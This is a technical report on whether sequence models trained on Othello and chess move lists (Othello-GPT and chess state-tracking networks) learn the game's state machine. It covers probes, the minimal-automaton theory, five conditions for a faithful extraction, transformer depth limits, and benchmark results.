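# Sequence models trained on board-game moves: when a decoded board counts as an extracted state machine

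## Models trained on game moves, and why their state machine is known

Othello-GPT is a neural network that predicts the next move in a game of the board game Othello. Its input is a list of the moves so far, such as "D3, C5", where each entry names the square on which a player put a disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on such lists, without the rules or a picture of the board. The square it ranks first is still usually legal, and a small classifier can recover the position of the discs from the numbers inside the network.

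Researchers disagree about how much evidence it takes to show that a network has a world model, an internal copy of the situation behind a sequence. Board games are useful for settling this because their rules are exact. The rules of Othello or chess define a state machine, which specifies every possible position and how each move turns one into another. Researchers can check a claim that a network has learned the game against that machine, move by move.

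### The rules of Othello and the notation of chess

In Othello, two players, Black and White, play on a board of eight columns (A to H) and eight rows (1 to 8, counted from the top). The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5, the four central squares. Black moves first. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The player then flips every disc in that line. Lines can run in any of the eight directions, and one move can flip several lines. A player must move if any move would flip a disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the colour with more discs wins.

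In the move list "D3, C5", Black's disc on D3 traps the white disc on D4 against the black one on D5, so D4 turns black. White's disc on C5 then traps D5 against E5, so D5 turns white. Neither D4 nor D5 appears in the move list, yet both have changed colour. Black now holds D3, D4 and E4, White holds C5, D5 and E5, and Black has five legal moves: B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts a network's errors by the three ways a move can break the rules. In the position just reached, D4 is illegal for Black because a disc is already there. A1 is empty, but a black disc there would flank no white discs. E3 would be legal for White, but it is Black's turn.

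Counting the moves in Othello-GPT's input is not enough to work out who plays next, because the model has no symbol for a pass. Its vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square outside the centre four, so when a player passes, the list shows two moves in a row by the same side. The later models in *MetaOthello* (2026) make this easier by including a symbol for a pass.

The common computer notation for chess gives a move's start square and then its end square, so e2e4 moves whatever stands on e2 to e4. Castling is written as the king's move (e1g1), and a promotion adds a letter for the new piece (e7e8q). The notation does not name the piece that moves, so a reader who sees f1b5 in the middle of a game has to work out from the earlier moves that a bishop stands on f1.

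### The network and its training

In next-move training, the network receives the first moves of a recorded game (the prefix) and assigns a probability to each of the 60 squares. The training procedure looks up the move that really came next and adjusts the network's weights a little, so that this move would have received a higher probability. For a game with moves y₁ to y_T, the quantity that training lowers is

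L = − Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over t = 2, …, T.

Legality affects the loss only through the data, because the formula has no term for it. If a program generated the games by picking each move at random from the legal ones, the loss is lowest when the model gives every legal square the same probability, which after "D3, C5" means one fifth for each of the five. If people played the games, predicting which moves people prefer also lowers the loss.

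Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on each kind of data. The random-play version learned from 20 million generated games. For the championship version, they collected about 140,000 tournament games from two websites and trained on four fifths of them. Both versions have the same design, an 8-layer transformer, which is the architecture behind GPT language models. Cao and colleagues count 25.3 million parameters in it. The transformer turns every move in the prefix into a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer then rewrites these vectors, using an operation called attention to mix in information from earlier moves but not later ones. The vectors each layer produces are the network's activations. After the eighth layer, a final step converts the vector at the last move into 60 scores, one per square. The squares enter as 60 arbitrary symbols and nothing else in the design describes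 the board, so the network has to learn from the games alone that C4 lies next to B4.

On games held back from training, Li and colleagues found that the top-ranked square was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the random-play version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had merely memorised games, they retrained the random-play version after removing every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. Memorised games cannot explain that result, although they note that some of the removed positions can still occur in training through other openings. (They list the openings as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which would fit a start with the colours swapped; the official ones are C4, D3, E6 and F5.)

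Checking only the top-ranked square is a lenient test, since it ignores everything the network ranks lower. Cao and colleagues measured the probability that the random-play network would generate an illegal move and found that it was small but grew with the length of the game, up to 7.1% at move 58.

### Why the true state is known

A state machine, or deterministic finite automaton, has five parts. For Othello they are:

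- a finite set of states, each one an arrangement of discs together with the side to move;
- a finite set of moves, here the 60 squares;
- a transition rule, which gives exactly one next state for each state and each move (place the disc, flip what it flanks, settle whose turn comes next);
- a start state, with four discs in the centre and Black to move;
- a set of accepting states, which are the states that count as valid.

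Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a version in which every state is accepting except the reject state. An illegal move leads to the reject state, and no move leads out of it. Running the machine on a list of moves means applying the transition rule to each move in order, beginning in the start state. The list is a legal game, or the beginning of one, if the machine does not end in the reject state.

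The state machine is finite but too large to write out as a table. Analysts estimate that Othello has at most about 10²⁸ legal positions and a game tree of size around 10⁵⁸, so vast numbers of different prefixes must lead to the same position. A short program can still compute the state after any prefix, which is all the check requires.

Ordinary text, such as a novel, also describes a changing situation, but no one can state the full situation after each word, let alone say which next words it permits. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues gave this reason for turning to chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). A chess program can supply the right answer for every position, including positions that no one has played, and can sort illegal predictions by what went wrong.

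"Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking" describes transformers trained on up to 200,000 chess games and tested with prompts, without any classifier. The notation writes each move as two squares, so a prompt can stop halfway through a move. For example, a prompt can give the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by only "f1", and the network then predicts the next square. White's bishop stands on f1 and can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network had failed to register the bishop on f1, and a prediction of g2 would suggest that it had lost track of the pawn on g2. In another variant, piece letters were scattered through the training games, so that ending a prompt with "N" is a way to ask where a knight is. With the largest training set, the answers to these piece-letter prompts were always legal.

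Tests of this sort examine only a network's output, so they don't show whether the network represents the board internally, or in what form. In 2022, Li and colleagues addressed this problem by examining the activations directly. They used Othello, a simpler game whose tree is still far too large to memorise.

### From a decoded board to a state machine

Their main tool was the probe, a small classifier that researchers train once the network's weights are fixed. The probe takes the activations after some prefix as input and predicts a fact that a program can supply, such as whether C5 is empty, black or white. If it predicts well on games it was not trained on, the activations carry that information. When *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-measured probes on Othello-GPT, even the simplest kind got about 99% of squares right with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

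Decoding the board with a probe does not by itself show that the network runs the game's state machine. In the usual account, which appears in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. A probe alone supports neither step. Let h(s) be the activations after prefix s, and b(s) the true board. A successful probe is a function g such that g(h(s)) = b(s) for nearly every s. That equation includes neither the transition from one board to the next nor the network's prediction, and a state machine needs both. Its next state must follow from the current state and the move, and the moves it permits must depend only on the current state, however the game reached it. The rest of this report examines whether a decodable board amounts to a state machine that the network runs and, if not, what further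 evidence would show that the network runs one.

Freeborn and Cao and colleagues agree that the board can be decoded, but differ on how much else that shows. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) separates the claim that the board is present in the activations from the claim that the network's behaviour depends on it. Probes mainly support the first claim. Testing the second requires interventions, experiments that deliberately change the activations to see whether the predicted moves change to match. He thinks Othello-GPT has passed both tests and concludes that it has a systematic understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues are more reserved, and hold that decoded states alone reveal little about whether a model has captured the dynamics.

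Suppose half of a network's activations hold a perfect record of the board, and the other half hold only the last two moves. The output step uses only the second half, looking up the usual reply to those two moves in a table based on the training games. A probe on all the activations would decode the board with 100% accuracy, even though the network doesn't use the board record to predict moves.

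Suppose this network receives the openings "D3, C3, C4" and "C4, C3, D3". Both lead to the same position, with Black on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4, White on C3 and E5, and White to move. The only legal replies are E3 and C5. For the first opening the network looks up "C3, C4" and finds, say, E3. For the second it looks up "C3, D3" and finds C5. Both replies are legal, so a legality test would not reveal that the network has treated one state as two. Its reply depended on the order of moves, which the state machine discards. Overwriting the stored board with a completely different position would not change the reply. If a game reaches a position where the usual reply is illegal, the network will give that reply anyway, because it does not use the correct board stored in its activations.

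A model could also fail in a subtler way, by representing the board without using the game's transitions to compute it. A transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every step, and its training doesn't require it to derive the board after twenty moves from the board after nineteen. It might instead work out each square separately from the list, using shortcuts that give the right answer in most games. A probe would decode a correct board in either case.

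Real networks can come close to the invented one. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions along the shortest path. Its top-ranked next turn was valid almost 100% of the time, and a probe recovered the current intersection in 91% of cases. They then took pairs of different routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. It scored 0.10, where a true map scores 1. The test is severe, because a pair fails if even one sampled continuation is allowed after one route and not after the other. A second network, trained on random walks through the same streets, did better on every measure. The probe recovered its location in 99% of cases, but it scored only 0.50 on continuations, so it still failed to treat two routes to the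 same state alike about half the time.

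## Writing down the state machine and the conditions for a faithful extraction

Researchers must define the state before they can test whether a network responds the same way to two move sequences that reach the same state. Two games of Othello or chess can reach the same arrangement of pieces and still differ in which moves are legal next, so the arrangement alone, though the natural choice, does not fully specify the state.

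### The board and the full state

An Othello board doesn't show whose turn it is. After "D3, C5", Black can play B6, C6, D6, E6 or F6. If White were to move with the same six discs on the board, the legal moves would instead be C3, D2, E3 and F3. Counting the discs doesn't always show whose turn it is, because a pass changes the turn without adding a disc.

In *Semi-Strongly Solved*, Takizawa (2024) counts the side to move as part of the position, along with any counters that the rules need. He also treats a forced pass as a move, the only legal one for a player who cannot place a disc. Othello-GPT's move lists omit passes, so the transition rule for those lists must also check after each move whether the opponent can play and, if not, give the turn back to the player who just moved.

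Leaving the side to move out of the state can distort a test. Vafa and colleagues also ran their test of matching continuations on Othello, using pairs of games that reach the same board. If one game contains a pass that the other lacks, the side to move differs, and even a perfect model would fail the comparison. Such pairs are probably rare.

Chess needs more additions. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, train networks to predict the complete state after every move, and they write that state as 75 labels. Of these, 64 give the contents of the squares, each with 13 possible values (empty, or one of six pieces in either colour). The other 11 cover:

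- the side to move (one label);
- the right to castle on either side of the board, for each player (four labels);
- the square for an en passant capture, which takes a pawn that has just advanced two squares and is legal only on the very next move (two labels);
- the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, which the rules use for draws (two labels);
- the move number (two labels).

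Their main measure, exact-state accuracy, counts a prediction as correct only if all 75 labels are right. But the labels omit the earlier positions of the game, which a referee needs to rule on draws by repetition. If a player has to claim such a draw, play can continue and repetition does not affect which moves are legal. If the fifth occurrence of a position ends the game automatically, as it does under the current international rules, the full state must also record how often each position has occurred.

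The castling labels are easy to overlook because their effect can be delayed. In the opening "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 g8f6 f3g1 f6g8", two knights go out and come back, and in "e2e4 e7e5 e1e2 e8e7 e2e1 e7e8", the kings do. Both openings end with the same board, the same side to move and the same counters. Neither player may castle in the second game, but White's legal next moves are the same in both because a bishop and a knight still stand between White's king and the nearer rook. The difference appears after a further "g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 g8f6", when White can castle with e1g1 in the first game but not in the second. No shorter continuation separates the two states, so a test of only the next move would not catch a network that had confused them.

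### Three parts that define a game

*MetaOthello* represents each game of this kind as a triple (B₀, V, U). B₀ is the starting board. V is the legality rule, which takes a board and returns the set of legal moves. U is the update rule, which takes a move and a board and returns the next board. There are 65 moves, one for each square and one for the pass.

The triple makes it easy to say which part of a game has changed. One of the variants in *MetaOthello*, NoMidFlip, keeps the starting board and legality rule of Othello but flips only the outermost two discs of a flanked line. Another, DelFlank, changes all three parts: the discs start spread out, a player may move to any square next to a disc of their own, and flanked discs leave the board. (The experiments with networks trained on these games come later, under "Testing whether the model uses the decoded board".)

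*MetaOthello* defines V and U as taking only a board of black, white and empty squares. That is not quite enough for Othello, because the legal moves also depend on whose turn it is. We can fix this by adding the side to move to the input of both rules, or by describing each square as mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player to move. With the second fix, U has to swap the labels whenever the turn changes. Below, V(q) means the legal moves in a full state q, and U(a, q) means the full state that follows when a player makes move a.

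### The smallest machine

A state can always include more information, such as the last move or the time since the last pass. The Myhill–Nerode theorem determines the minimum it needs. Two prefixes s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if they allow the same continuations, meaning that for every list of further moves x, s₁ followed by x is legal exactly when s₂ followed by x is legal. This equivalence sorts all move lists into classes, with all illegal lists in a single class that corresponds to the reject state.

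By the theorem, a finite state machine for a game exists exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. Any other machine of that size is the same machine with its states renamed. For any two states of the smallest machine, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. In the chess example, that continuation was five moves long.

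An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so the number of classes is finite, but the classes do not correspond one to one with boards. All full boards allow the same continuations, namely none, so they form one class whatever the colours of the discs. Games that end early because neither player can move also belong to this class, so the smallest machine for Othello's move lists doesn't record who won.

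Before the game ends, the colours of some discs stop affecting which moves are legal. Suppose A1 is the only empty square. Whether a player can move there depends only on the 21 discs in row 1, column A and the diagonal from A1 to H8. The other 42 discs could have any colours without changing which moves are legal, now or later.

Swapping all the colours together with the side to move also leaves the legal continuations unchanged, since a player's options depend only on which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. If two prefixes lead to such a pair of positions, they belong to the same class. The state of the smallest machine therefore doesn't record which discs are black and which are white, and a board in mine/yours coding is enough to determine it. Rotating the board does change the class, because moves are labelled by square and the legal squares rotate too. In chess, the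 move number can also be left out of the state, because no rule about legal moves depends on it.

A probe can therefore recover more than the minimal machine contains. If it decodes the colours of a full board, it has found information in the activations that predicting legal moves doesn't require. The network may keep that information because training never penalised keeping it. A network that had lost the 42 irrelevant colours would score badly on a probe but still have everything it needed for legal play. Probe accuracy on the full board can thus overstate how well a network tracks the minimal machine's state in some positions and understate it in others.

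### A game with nine states

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and nobody wins by making a line. The rest of the argument is easier to follow with two columns of height two, because that game is small enough to write out. A move is the number of a column that is not full, and the state is the number of discs in column 1 followed by the number in column 2.

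| State | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | none |

The 19 legal prefixes, counting the empty one, lead to these nine states. The prefixes "1, 2" and "2, 1" both lead to (1, 1), although swapping the order swaps which player owns the disc in each column. The state leaves out ownership because it never affects which moves are legal.

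All nine states are necessary. Four of them allow both columns as the next move, so only longer continuations distinguish them. For example, "1, 1" is legal from (0, 1) but not from (1, 0). The minimal machine consists of these nine states and the reject state for illegal lists.

### Why nobody can write out the table for Othello

If each of the 64 squares could be black, white or empty, there would be 3⁶⁴ boards, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰. The four central squares are never empty, which lowers the figure to about 6.8 × 10²⁹. Many of those boards can never occur in a game, so the estimated number of legal positions is lower still, at 10²⁸. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) takes this estimate from earlier work, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, still gives it. It is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and nobody has checked it by counting. When Takizawa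 tried to list every reachable position on a six-by-six board, he ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10¹² positions.

The figure for chess is better supported. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp describes randomly sampling two million positions and, with help from others, determining whether a game could reach each one.

With about ten legal moves per position, a transition table for Othello would need around 10²⁹ entries. The only machine anyone could write out is a factored one, in which the state is a list of variables (one per square, plus the side to move) and each variable has its own update rule.

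When D4 holds a white disc and Black plays D3, the rule for D4 turns the disc black in four cases: D5 is black; D5 is white and D6 is black; D5 and D6 are white and D7 is black; or D5, D6 and D7 are white and D8 is black. Otherwise the disc stays white. Similar short lists cover the other moves that could flip D4. The rule depends only on D4 and the 27 other squares that share a row, column or diagonal with it. The rule for the side to move is more awkward because checking for a pass means looking for a legal move anywhere on the board.

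A state machine extracted from Othello-GPT would have to take this form, with a decoder and an update rule for every square. Researchers can't run it on every legal game, so a claim about all of them needs either a proof or a sample chosen with likely failures in mind.

### Five conditions

Let q(s) be the true full state after prefix s, and let d(s) be the state that a fixed decoder, typically a set of probes, reads from the network's activations after s. Let A(s) be the set of moves the network allows after s.

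The definition of A(s) needs a threshold, because a trained network gives every symbol at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues mostly count a move as allowed if its probability exceeds 1%. This threshold is safe for a network trained on random-play Othello games. Takizawa, in *The maximum number of legal moves of Othello in reachable positions*, proves that a player never has more than 33 legal moves (34 if unreachable positions are included), so a perfect model would give each legal move at least 3%. A network trained on human games is harder to judge this way, since it may correctly give a legal but terrible move almost no probability. Othello-GPT also has no symbol for the end of a game and always gives some square the highest probability, so A(s) is defined as empty when the decoded state has no legal moves.

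The machine that the decoder reads from a network is a faithful extraction if it meets five conditions:

- Read-out: the decoded state is the true one, d(s) = q(s), after every prefix.
- Output: the network allows exactly the moves that are legal in the decoded state, A(s) = V(d(s)), including where the decoded state is wrong.
- Transition: decoding after a move gives the same result as applying the rules to the state decoded before it, d(sa) = U(a, d(s)).
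- Use: the network's output runs through the decoded state. If researchers change the activations so that the decoder reads some other state, the network allows the moves that it would normally allow in that state.
- Range: all this holds on every legal sequence of moves, however unlike the training games it is.

The output condition covers wrong decodings because they help show whether the network's moves depend on what the probe reads. If a probe misreads a disc and the network still allows the moves that are legal on the true board, the network must be getting its moves from something else. If the network instead makes the exact mistake that the misread disc would predict, that is evidence that the probe has found the state that produces the moves.

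Freeborn gives a comparable list for what he calls systematic understanding: an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" that connect the model to its target, and reliable prediction. A decoder is a bridge principle in this sense. Unlike the five conditions, which are all or nothing, systematic understanding comes in degrees.

### Why the conditions give the right language

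A network that meets these conditions cannot play a different game, so the conditions are not arbitrary. The proof requires only that the decoder reads the start state correctly and that the output and transition conditions hold on every legal prefix.

The first step shows by induction that the decoded state is right after every legal prefix. Before any move, it is right by assumption. Suppose it is right after some legal prefix s, so that d(s) = q(s), and let a be a legal next move. By the transition condition, d(sa) = U(a, d(s)) = U(a, q(s)), which is the true state q(sa).

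Next, the output condition gives A(s) = V(d(s)) = V(q(s)), so after every legal prefix the network allows exactly the legal moves.

The network's language is the set of move lists it can generate by always choosing an allowed move. This language equals the set of legal move lists, by induction on length. Both sets contain the empty list. Suppose they also contain the same lists of length k. If the network can generate a list of length k + 1, the first k moves form a legal prefix. Allowed and legal moves coincide after every legal prefix, so the last move is legal, and so is the whole list. The same argument in reverse shows that the network can generate every legal list of length k + 1.

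The last part of this argument is close to a result by Vafa and colleagues, who prove that a model has exactly the game's language if and only if it allows exactly the legal moves after every legal prefix. Their result doesn't involve a decoder, so a network could have the correct language without containing anything that resembles a board.

The proof also depends on exact equality. If each update were right with probability 99.9% and errors never cancelled out, the state would still be right only about 94% of the time after 59 moves. Nearly perfect output can be even weaker evidence that a model tracks the state. In the seven-column game with 1,000 rows, Vafa and colleagues consider a model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh. This model has no information about the grid, yet it predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states.

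### Failing one condition at a time

If every condition can fail while the others hold, then each needs its own test. This is true of all but one of them.

A model that applies the right rules from the wrong starting state can fail the read-out condition alone. For example, a model of the nine-state game might start its count at (1, 0). It would update correctly and allow exactly the moves that are legal in the state it holds, but that state would always be wrong. A network could do the same in Othello by starting with the colours of the four central discs swapped. Which condition fails depends on the decoder. In the nine-state game, a decoder that subtracted the extra disc would read the start correctly, but the output condition would then fail, because after one disc in column 1 the model would not allow a second, although the decoded column had room.

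To fail only the output condition, a model must track the state correctly but apply a faulty legality rule. For example, it might keep perfect column counts but always allow a move in column 1, even when that column is full. Probes of its state would not detect the error.

A model whose decoded state is right after every legal prefix also passes the transition test, because the decoded state is right both before and after each move, and the true states follow the rules by definition. In symbols, d(sa) = q(sa) = U(a, q(s)) = U(a, d(s)). This holds even for a network that works out each board from the whole move list, so passing the test does not show that the network computes each board from the previous one. The test becomes informative when read-out is imperfect, as it is in every real network. If a probe misreads a disc after move 20, a network that carries its state forward should still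 have the error after move 21, along with any wrong flips that follow from it. If the error disappears, the network probably computed the next board some other way.

The use condition can fail even when read-out, output and transition hold on every legal sequence, so testing it requires an intervention. In the nine-state game, a network could look up the allowed moves in a table with one row for each of the 19 legal prefixes, while a separate counter kept the correct pair of numbers but had no connection to the output. The other three conditions would hold, but changing the counter would not change the output. No table could cover Othello's roughly 10⁵⁸ games, but a network could hold two copies of the board and use only the one that the probe doesn't read.

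Range differs from the other four conditions in that it specifies the games on which they must hold. A model fails only this condition if it meets the others on some legal games but not all. If the training games for the nine-state game all began with column 1, a model might count perfectly after that opening and produce nonsense after the other one. Walker and Lyons designed their chess benchmark to expose this kind of failure. They train models on human games and test them on both human games and games of random legal moves. Because random games tend to last longer, one of the random test sets is cut to the lengths of human games. On human games, the four architectures they compared had largely levelled out by about 18 million parameters. On the random games of matched length, the architectures still differed at the largest size tested, about 43 million parameters, so testing only on human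 games would have missed these differences.

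## Choosing the network and the training games

A network might fail the five conditions because it never learned the game's state machine, or because its design cannot run that machine. Theory can partly settle before training whether a design can run the machine. The answer depends on how many sequential steps the network can take and how long the games last.

### Carrying the state or looking back

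A recurrent network reads one move at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, which it updates after every move:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t).

Here x_t is the vector for move t, and g is the same function at every step. The equation has the same form as the game's transition rule, q_t = U(a_t, q_{t−1}), so a recurrent network can run the machine for any number of moves if g can represent U. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that a single recurrent layer can simulate any finite state machine.

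A transformer keeps no running state of this kind. At each move it has access to the whole list of moves so far, but each layer can use only what the layer below has computed. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it can perform at most eight of these steps in sequence, whether the game is at move 10 or move 59. It therefore can't use a separate layer for each move, and by move 59 each layer would have to handle seven or eight moves at once.

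### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and colleagues make this limit precise with circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the depth of the circuits that solve them, meaning the longest chain of logic gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. These circuits may include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. Earlier work showed that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The class NC¹ contains all of TC⁰ and allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

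Tracking a chess board from start and end squares is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that a constant-depth solution would yield one for every other problem in the class. The proof uses chess moves to shuffle five pieces, a black rook that starts on a8 and black queens that start on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The twelve half-moves "a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1" swap the pieces on a8 and c8 and leave the rest of the board as it was, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Each black move runs along a row or column, so a rook or a queen can make it, and the same list works however the five pieces are arranged. Other lists swap other pairs. To find the rook after many swaps, a network has to combine them in order, and computer scientists already knew that combining permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹.

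So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track chess boards through move lists of every length. The notation matters because, if each move also named the piece, the last move to touch a square would usually be enough to tell what stands on it.

The same limit applies to some networks that look recurrent, such as the state-space models S4 and Mamba. Their update, h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, is linear, and the matrix A_t either stays the same at every step or is diagonal, so that it only rescales each number in the state separately. These restrictions let a computer process all the steps in parallel, which speeds up training but also keeps the models within TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues show that either a full matrix that depends on the current input or a nonlinear function in each update removes the limit.

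They also trained networks to combine even permutations of five objects, and recorded the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length. One recurrent layer was enough at every length, but transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The same happened with another set of 60 operations, which constant-depth circuits can handle, so trained networks may not learn everything that the theory allows.

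Adding recurrence to a transformer can greatly improve its accuracy on sequences longer than those in training. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, fed part of the network's final state back in at the next step. Given sequences of swaps among five objects, eight times as long as those in training, their model found the final arrangement 97% of the time, compared with under 1% for an ordinary transformer. But in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), the accuracy of recurrent models fell close to chance on much longer sequences.

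### Shortcuts for games that end

The chess proof leaves out draws and needs move lists of unlimited length. Under the current international rules, a game ends after 150 half-moves without a capture or pawn move, which leaves room for only twelve of the swaps above. Othello games last at most 60 moves. The theorem rules nothing out at these lengths, and a shallow network may be able to reach the right state by a different route.

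*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls such a route a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of moves. Its general construction combines moves before applying them to a state. Each move is a function from states to states, so one layer can merge each move with the move before it into a single function. The next layer can merge pairs into groups of four, and after k layers each function covers 2ᵏ moves. Applying the merged function to the start state gives the current state. Six layers cover 64 moves, so Othello-GPT's eight layers are roughly deep enough for this.

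The construction needs vectors with about as many entries as the machine has states. This is practical for the nine-state game, but Othello has an estimated 10²⁸ positions, and each of Othello-GPT's vectors has only 512 entries. A network of realistic size therefore needs a shortcut that exploits the structure of the particular game.

Parts of the state have easy shortcuts. In the nine-state game, one attention layer can count the discs in both columns. In Othello, the occupied squares are the four central ones and every square in the move list, regardless of order. Only the colours of the discs depend on the order of moves, so they should be harder for a shallow network to compute than occupancy.

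Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training produces shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 small state machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. There were far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorised them.

These solutions broke down on unusual inputs. One of the machines tracks parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A recurrent network can do this by storing one bit and flipping it at each 1. The transformers' accuracy fell on sequences with totals that were rare in training, so they seem instead to have counted all the 1s and then looked up whether the total was odd. Their accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, while a recurrent network stayed at 100% in both tests. A shortcut can depend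 on a quantity outside the machine's state, here the total, and can fail when that quantity has an unfamiliar value even if the state is familiar. Such a network would pass on typical games but fail the range condition, one of the five conditions.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that, for a fixed state machine, the input length a transformer can handle grows exponentially with its number of layers. A wide enough 8-layer transformer could therefore, in principle, give the right board after every legal sequence of 60 moves, though not by updating the board once per move. The theory leaves open whether a network of Othello-GPT's actual width can do this exactly.

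Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found that the amount of data needed to learn state tracking grows much faster with the number of states and the sequence length for transformers than for recurrent networks. The transformers also learned a largely separate solution for each length, so training on one length barely helped with another and sometimes hurt. If Othello-GPT learned in the same way, good results at move 20 would be weak evidence of good results at move 50, and an average over the whole game could hide a failure at particular lengths.

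### Ten million chess games

Walker and Lyons compare transformers with recurrent networks on chess. They train the networks on 10 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read each move as one symbol that encodes the start square, the end square and any promotion. After every move, they must predict the 75 labels of the full state.

That makes the training very different from Othello-GPT's. The loss compares these networks' predictions with the correct state labels after every move, and the networks never predict a move. The experiment therefore tests whether a design can learn to compute the state when the training data supply it, not whether next-move training would produce the same ability. For chess, the thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that next-move transformers learned to track the board when trained on enough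 games, and that with fewer games they did better if training also gave them information about the board.

Walker and Lyons test an ordinary transformer and three recent recurrent designs, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. The recurrent designs use linear updates that depend on the current move in richer ways than the original Mamba's do. Walker and Lyons test each design at four sizes, with one, two, four and six layers and roughly 3, 8, 18 and 40 million parameters respectively. The models with more layers also use wider vectors, so comparing sizes doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

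Each of the three test sets has 10,000 games: human games, which average 69 half-moves; random games, which average 328; and the same random games cut to human lengths. The table gives exact-state accuracy as a percentage.

| Network | Layers | Human games | Random, length-matched | Random, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | 26.69 | 12.38 | 2.63 |
| Transformer | 2 | 74.44 | 39.10 | 8.58 |
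| Transformer | 4 | 99.86 | 92.51 | 59.45 |
| Transformer | 6 | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 1 | 41.23 | 19.44 | 4.14 |
| SLiCE | 2 | 96.57 | 74.65 | 33.16 |
| SLiCE | 4 | 99.85 | 94.40 | 70.85 |
| SLiCE | 6 | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 1 | 51.97 | 26.47 | 5.66 |
| Mamba-3 | 2 | 98.13 | 81.62 | 33.31 |
| Mamba-3 | 4 | 99.94 | 97.52 | 68.78 |
| Mamba-3 | 6 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1 | 49.47 | 23.68 | 5.05 |
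| Gated DeltaNet | 2 | 99.12 | 88.43 | 36.15 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 4 | 99.93 | 98.06 | 56.88 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 6 | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

The transformer performs much worse than every recurrent design when it has one or two layers, as the theory would suggest. With six layers, it outperforms SLiCE on the length-matched random games, so recurrence does not guarantee better tracking at ordinary game lengths.

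On human games, accuracy ranges from 99.85% to 99.94% with four layers and from 99.95% to 99.99% with six. On random games of the same lengths, it ranges from 92.51% to 98.06% with four layers and from 96.60% to 99.03% with six. The rules are also the same, and every move symbol in the random games occurs in training, so the drop must come from the unfamiliar positions and move orders.

About 17% of the human test prefixes also occur in training, but the six-layer networks still score at least 99.93% on the rest, so memorised games don't explain their high scores on human games. The networks may instead rely on regularities of human play, such as the squares where people usually put their pieces.

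The full-length random games are much harder. The best network, the six-layer Mamba-3, tracks only 11% of them from start to finish without an error. The six-layer Gated DeltaNet scores 98.71% on the length-matched games and 61.19% on the full-length ones. Within the full-length games, its score drops from 87% between half-moves 160 and 180 to 13% between half-moves 240 and 260.

That collapse is less severe than it looks, because the exact-state score includes two move counters. Gated DeltaNet gets all 64 squares right after 87.44% of prefixes, but both counters right after only 65.92%. One of the counters is the move number, which has no effect on which moves are legal. Without the counters, Gated DeltaNet rises from last place to second, with 87.43%, and the transformer comes last, with 81.10%. Researchers testing whether a network tracks the smallest machine for legal moves should therefore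 look at the separate parts of the state as well as the exact-state score.

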